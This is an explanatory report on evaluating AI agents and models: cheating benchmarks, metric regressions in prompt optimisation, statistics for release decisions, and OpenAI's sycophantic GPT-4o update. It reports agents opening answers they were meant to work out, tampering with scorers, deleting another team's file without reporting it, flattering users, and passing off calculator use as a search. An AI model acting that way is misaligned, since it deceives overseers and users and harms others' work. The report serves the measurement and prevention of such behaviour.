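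The two organisations count different acts. Phan and colleagues mostly test whether an agent will look at an answer it should have worked out itself. Each assignment implies that the agent should do its own work, for example because an interviewer will assess it, and most contain a clue that leads to a reference answer. An agent can find the clue without cheating, but in most categories it cheats if it opens the answer, even if it reads only the first lines, rejects what it finds or reports it afterwards.

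Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on what it calls ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. CheatBench has no close equivalent of this case, because the agent harmed another team's work and didn't copy anything.

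CheatBench also puts agents under unusual pressure, because in several categories honest work can't succeed and the agent doesn't know it. In a jigsaw-counting task, the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number. In a protein design task, it accepts only planted sequences. After seven rejected designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file with its next command. A person might also be more tempted to cheat after seven unexplained failures, so these rates probably overstate how often the agents would cheat on work they can do.

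Another likely reason is how clearly the agent knows the rules. CheatBench usually leaves the expectation of honest work implicit, because users rarely list everything they would object to. Phan and colleagues also repeated the tests with a short reminder added to the instructions:

| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 37% | 46% | 47% |
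| To submit its own work | 80% | 22% | 16% | 4% |
| Not to cheat | 59% | 17% | 13% | 3% |

Without a reminder, GPT-6 Astra does worse than Muse Spark. With either reminder, it has the lowest rate of the four, and its score falls within the range Gray Swan reported. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate stays high throughout, as it does in Gray Swan's test. Gray Swan's scenarios may simply make the limits clearer, but outsiders can't easily check this because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

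Which condition is more relevant depends on how a company instructs its agents. The rates with a reminder suit a company that always gives its agents explicit rules, while the rates without one suit a company whose staff type short requests. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that instructions like the reminder can sometimes manage cheating effectively, but that smarter models may find unexpected ways around them.

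The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can also affect how often the model cheats. Muse Spark cheated in 41.6% of cases on average with its developer's harness and in 96.6% with a general one. For GPT-6 Astra, the averages were nearly equal, at 51.7% and 49.2%. These figures exclude sycophancy, one of CheatBench's ten categories, which measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's views rather than how often it cheats.

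The overall CheatBench score is a particularly poor guide for choosing a coding agent. GPT-6 Sol has one of the higher overall rates but 0% in software engineering, while Muse Spark has the second-lowest overall rate of the nine agents but cheated on half of its coding tasks. Each agent had only about 20 coding tasks, however, and a 0% result on 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The coding category also looks mainly for agents that search for an existing fix, so it provides little evidence about hard-coding, the main focus of EvilGenie.

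Published rankings go out of date quickly. When CheatBench first appeared, the lowest cheating rate was GPT-6 Astra's 48.2%, as Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported. Claude Opus 5.5, added later, had a rate of 11%.

Agents' suspicions about being tested don't seem to explain the low rates. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% for the rest. This doesn't mean that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent that has found the planted clue has both more reason to suspect a test and more opportunity to cheat.

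Other tests have produced even lower rates. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Averaging these numbers wouldn't give a company a general cheating rate, because the tests differ in their opportunities to cheat, their rules and their definitions of cheating. A company can instead run its candidate agents on a sample of its own tasks, with its own harness and usual instructions, and count the acts it would object to.

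Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to 0%, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. The lowest rate TechRadar reported from the test was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. If that rate held independently for every opportunity, an agent with 100 opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

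## Deciding what a measured drop means and whether to release

When a company compares a new version of its system with the old one on a dozen metrics, some will usually have dropped. A drop can be a good reason to stop the release, but it can also come from chance or a fault in the test. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) found a very large drop, then discovered that it meant something quite different from what it seemed to.

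### The alarm

A prompt for a language model often sets several requirements, such as a correct answer, a fixed format and a list of sources. A prompt optimiser rewrites the prompt to raise one score, usually correctness. Han and Kim asked what happens to the other requirements.

They tested three optimisers, each of which uses a language model to propose new prompts. GEPA has the model reflect on earlier attempts, MIPROv2 learns from small batches of questions which instructions tend to score well, and TextGrad turns written criticism into edits. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. For the two question-answering tasks, the initial prompt contained these requirements:

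| Requirement | What a program checked |
|---|---|
| Reply with one JSON object (a text format that other programs can read) and nothing else | The whole output is valid JSON with the right fields |
| List the paragraphs that support the answer (HotpotQA only) | Every cited title appears in the input, and answerable questions have at least one |
| Write "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain the answer | The answer to each unanswerable question is that word |
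| Keep the answer to 20 words | The word count |

The optimisers received only the correctness score, which for these two tasks was exact match. Each optimiser ran three times on each task. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the prompts.

Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, definitions and statistical tests before the main runs, so they couldn't choose whichever definition gave the most striking result. They recorded the plan in their own code repository, which is weaker than depositing it with an outside registry.

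Their main measure resembles a count of negative flips, but for requirements:

*net regression = (new violations − repaired violations) ÷ number of test items*

A new violation is an item that met the requirement under the initial prompt but fails it under the optimised one. When the initial prompt was run twice to find the noise floor, at most 0.7% of items newly violated any requirement on the second run.

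On HotpotQA, exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, depending on the optimiser. Valid citations fell by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points, at least 15 times the noise floor. The model also seemed to get worse at flagging unanswerable questions and keeping its answers short. This looked like a clear case of an optimised score rising at the expense of other behaviours.

The other tasks gave little support for that interpretation. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match also rose substantially, but violations of the "UNANSWERABLE" rule fell by 2.0 to 5.7 points. On IFEval, the initial prompt already scored 90.8%, and optimisation hardly changed the score.

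### The cause

Han and Kim noticed that violations of the citation, abstention and length requirements rose and fell together from run to run. That would be odd if the model had separately become worse at citing, abstaining and being brief, so they looked for a common cause.

Their program searched each output for a JSON object. If it found none, it counted every requirement about the content as violated. A missing answer therefore counted as a bad citation and as an answer of more than 20 words. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 (98.4%) came from outputs with no JSON object.

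In these outputs, the model restated the question and worked through the text until the output stopped. All 1,629 outputs without a usable answer, across both question-answering tasks, were exactly 200 tokens long, the limit Han and Kim had set. The optimised prompts had led the model to reason aloud first, and it often reached the limit before giving an answer.

Among questions where the program found an answer under both prompts, net regression on the content requirements was between −2.7 and +1.0 points. This comparison could make the optimised prompts look better than they are, because it leaves out the questions that need the longest reasoning, which are probably the hardest. Han and Kim therefore ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and every output contained a usable answer.

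| HotpotQA | Token limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs without a usable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Net regression, citations (points) | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
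| Net regression, abstention (points) | 200 | – | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| | 1,024 | – | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net regression, length (points) | 200 | – | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| | 1,024 | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

With more space, no content requirement got worse by more than half a point, and citations improved slightly. Exact match rose further. The extra space also moved MIPROv2 from last place to first among the optimisers.

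One real fault remained. The prompt still required the output to be only JSON, but 26% to 62% of outputs began with reasoning, compared with 2.7% under the initial prompt. A program that accepts only pure JSON would reject all of these outputs, while a more tolerant one would extract the JSON object. Reading the optimised prompts would not have revealed this, because they kept the requirement's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases.

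The strict format check didn't reveal it either, because the optimised prompts did better on it than the initial prompt. The initial prompt failed the check on 90.4% of HotpotQA outputs, mostly because the model put formatting marks around the JSON, which a program can easily strip.

Raising the token limit removed the large drop, which is strong evidence that the limit caused it. There is much weaker evidence that optimisers do no other harm. Han and Kim tested only one model as the answerer and did not run a planned repeat with an open model. Each optimiser had a small budget and tried between one and ten prompts per run. They estimate that, with so few runs, they could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more. They also did the diagnostic work after seeing the results and ran no significance tests on the figures for the larger limit.

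### Two automatic gates

Han and Kim also tried two simple ways of stopping an optimiser from breaking requirements.

The selection gate took the best candidates from each run and accepted one only if it had no net regression on any requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimised candidates and kept the initial prompt in all nine runs, so exact match stayed at 18.7% and the whole gain was lost. The gate had correctly detected that many answers were missing, but a higher token limit would have fixed that and allowed a gain of up to 45 points.

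The rule also made no allowance for noise. In three of the nine runs, the initial prompt failed when the gate compared it with itself, because the results on one or two items had changed. On SQuAD 2.0, the gate kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs.

The other gate worked during optimisation. It gave a score of zero to any output that violated a requirement and sent the optimiser a description of the violation. On HotpotQA, this raised GEPA's share of strictly valid JSON from 19% to 74% but lowered exact match from 53.6% to 47.4%. TextGrad's valid JSON rose from 64% to 78%, while exact match fell from 51.7% to 37.7%. MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its runs on the question-answering tasks, and Han and Kim could not determine why.

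With a 1,024-token limit, GEPA's and TextGrad's gated prompts were still 7 and 12 points less accurate than the ungated ones, and they produced less reasoning before the answer. Accuracy and the format rule may therefore be in real conflict, if the model answers better when it reasons first and the rule forbids that. Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately. They also regard both gates as simple reference points, so the results are weak evidence about optimisers designed to handle several objectives.

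### An order for checking a drop

An evaluator who sees a metric fall can check the possible explanations in this order, which starts with the ones that are cheapest to test:

1. Chance. Evaluate the unchanged old version twice. The drop should be clearly larger than the difference between those two runs.
2. A fault in the measurement. Read a sample of the failed cases. The scoring program may have missed the answers, the settings may differ from those in real use, or the tests may reject correct work, as overspecified coding tests do.
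3. One upstream cause behind several metrics. Check whether the metrics fell on the same cases. If they did, fix the cause and measure everything again.
4. An honest trade-off. See whether the gain holds up on a held-out metric. If it does, the company can decide whether it is worth the loss, or look for a way to avoid the loss, such as mixing ordinary data back into the training.
5. Gaming. Look for a gain that disappears on an independent measure of the same goal, or for outputs that earn points without doing the task.

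The question of gaming comes last because nobody can answer it reliably while the numbers may still be wrong. In Han and Kim's study, missing answers explained nearly all of the drop. The broken format rule is closer to a trade-off than to gaming, because the answers to unseen test questions had really improved. But nobody had chosen that trade-off, and a company whose software needs pure JSON would have had to reject it.

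Even if a fault in the test explains part of a drop, specification gaming may still explain the rest. A team that wants to release will be tempted to stop investigating at the first fault it finds, so it should fix the fault and measure again, as Han and Kim did.

The wrong settings can also hide a drop. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved much like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tested the model with reasoning on, then released it with reasoning off to save money, would have missed the fault.

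### How often chance raises an alarm

Adding metrics makes it more likely that an evaluator will notice real harm, but it also produces more false alarms. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64*

A company that blocked every update with a significant drop on any of 20 such metrics would therefore block 64% of harmless updates. Real metrics overlap, which usually makes the figure lower, but it remains well above 5%.

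The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 metrics then has to show a drop at the 0.25% level, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less. This makes real drops harder to detect, so keeping the same chance of finding one takes about 1.9 times as many test items.

Corrections also matter for leaderboards. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

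Another option is to repeat only the test that raised the alarm, using new items. Kaplan began with questions about seven aspects of a model's conduct. The overall score did not move, but two aspects seemed to shift: whether the model sought more resources for itself and whether it accepted human oversight. Because Kaplan had picked these two after seeing the results, the main experiment used newly written questions for both, so that a chance result in the first set could not carry over.

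A test set can also be too small to show a real drop. Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%. It accepts a 5% false alarm rate and wants 80% power, which means that it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. If each version gets its own test items, the standard formula gives

*items per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,840*

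The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the drop you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of items you need.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both versions the same items and analysing the difference on each one. This removes most of the noise caused by differences in item difficulty. Suppose the new version gets 4% of the items newly wrong and 2% newly right. The variance of the difference is then about 0.06, compared with 0.196 for separate sets, and roughly 1,170 items are enough to detect the net drop of 2 points. The company's clean set of 436 sentences would still be too small, because with the same share of changed answers it could reliably detect only a drop of at least about 3.3 points.

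These calculations assume that the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this for Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which makes the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from randomness in a language model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Miller advises against making the model's answers less random just to get a steadier score, because that changes the behaviour under test and can increase the noise.

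### How much loss to accept

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main with the older GPT-4o on requests for prohibited content. The new model did worse in three categories by amounts that were not significant, which OpenAI attributed to natural noise. That may be right, but a real decline would also look insignificant on a test with too few items. The decline was significant in two other categories. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs for one of these, sexual exploitation, and judged them to be of low severity. OpenAI released the model and promised improvements.

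A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The company first sets a margin, the largest loss it is willing to accept. The new version passes only if the data rule out a greater loss, so the lower end of the confidence interval must lie above minus the margin. These invented results use a margin of 1 point:

| Measured change | Confidence interval | Ordinary test for a drop | Non-inferiority test |
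|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 points | −0.8 to +0.2 | No significant drop | Pass |
| −0.3 points | −3.0 to +2.4 | No significant drop | Fail |
| −0.6 points | −0.9 to −0.3 | Significant drop | Pass |

A new version can fail because its test set was too small, even if it is no worse than the old one. It can also pass with a drop that is certainly real but small enough to tolerate.

Han and Kim judged their gates using a 1-point margin for exact match. In one TextGrad run, the penalty removed over 90% of the new violations, and exact match was 1.7 points higher than without it. But the lower end of the interval was −1.3 points, just outside the margin, so the run failed.

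Smaller margins require more test items. If both versions are 90% accurate and each gets its own items, showing that the loss is below 1 point takes about 11,100 items per version, with 80% power and a 5% chance of wrongly passing a version that is exactly 1 point worse. If both versions answer the same items and differ on 4% of them, about 2,500 items are enough. Statistics can't determine the right margin, because a 1-point loss may be trivial for film reviews and far too large for a system that screens for cancer.

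A release decision usually combines several such tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules used at Spotify. If a team wants people to play more music without playing many fewer podcasts, minutes of music are the success metric, which must improve significantly. Minutes of podcasts are a guardrail metric, which must pass a non-inferiority test. Spotify also checks all metrics, including success metrics, for significant deterioration, and checks that the experiment is valid, for example that the two groups have the intended sizes.

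Whether a company needs to correct for multiple tests depends on how it combines the results. If it will release a change that improves any one of ten success metrics, it has to correct for all ten, because each metric is another chance for a useless change to look good. If a change must pass all ten guardrails, a lucky pass on one isn't enough for release, and Schultzberg and colleagues prove that these tests need no such correction.

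Guardrails create the opposite problem, because a harmless change must pass all ten tests. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, the chance of that is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Raising the power of each test to 98% increases the chance to 82%, but takes more than twice as many test items. A company that keeps adding guardrails without adding data will eventually reject most of its good updates.

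Small permitted losses can also add up. If ten successive updates each lose 0.9 points, each may pass a test that allows a 1-point drop from the previous version, yet the last will be 9 points worse than the original. The company should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of these checks begin with a drop in a score. But in April 2025, the tests OpenAI relied on looked good when it had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and also validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

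OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It had also run an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. According to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), people were also more likely to return to the new model daily.

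OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in its release process measured it. Researchers at the company were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning from people who knew the model well and released it anyway because users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong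 decision.

The user metrics were a poor check on the training because they measured much the same thing as one of its rewards. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model earns more reward in training and then does better in the A/B test. This is the same problem as with Bing's queries and revenue. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

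The testers' unease could have led to a new metric. For instance, an evaluator could give the old and new models the same weak business plan, presented once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. A model that praises the plan much more when it belongs to the user is being sycophantic. Like the name swap, this test needs no correct answers, and a few hundred plans would have been enough to show a large change.

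Withdrawing the update did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly said the same of "the last couple of" updates. The company kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. A test that compared new models only with that version could have passed another sycophantic model.

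OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over behavioural problems even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It planned to let some users try certain updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

By August 2025, OpenAI was publishing a sycophancy score, where lower is better. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the drop comes from direct optimisation. Early measurements from real conversations are more informative. Sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users. But if a similar grader produced both the training reward and these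 figures, both could miss the same kinds of sycophancy.

Users' preferences still conflicted with safety. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, some of whom had said they preferred its warmth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

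OpenAI has since developed a way to look for problems that no existing test covers, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes recent conversations and replaces the old model's last reply with one from the new model. An automated audit then searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. Applied to past releases, the method would have caught GPT-5.1 using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

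Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. The largest error was for the calculator trick. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it replays only one reply, so it may miss how a user and a model influence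 each other over a long conversation.
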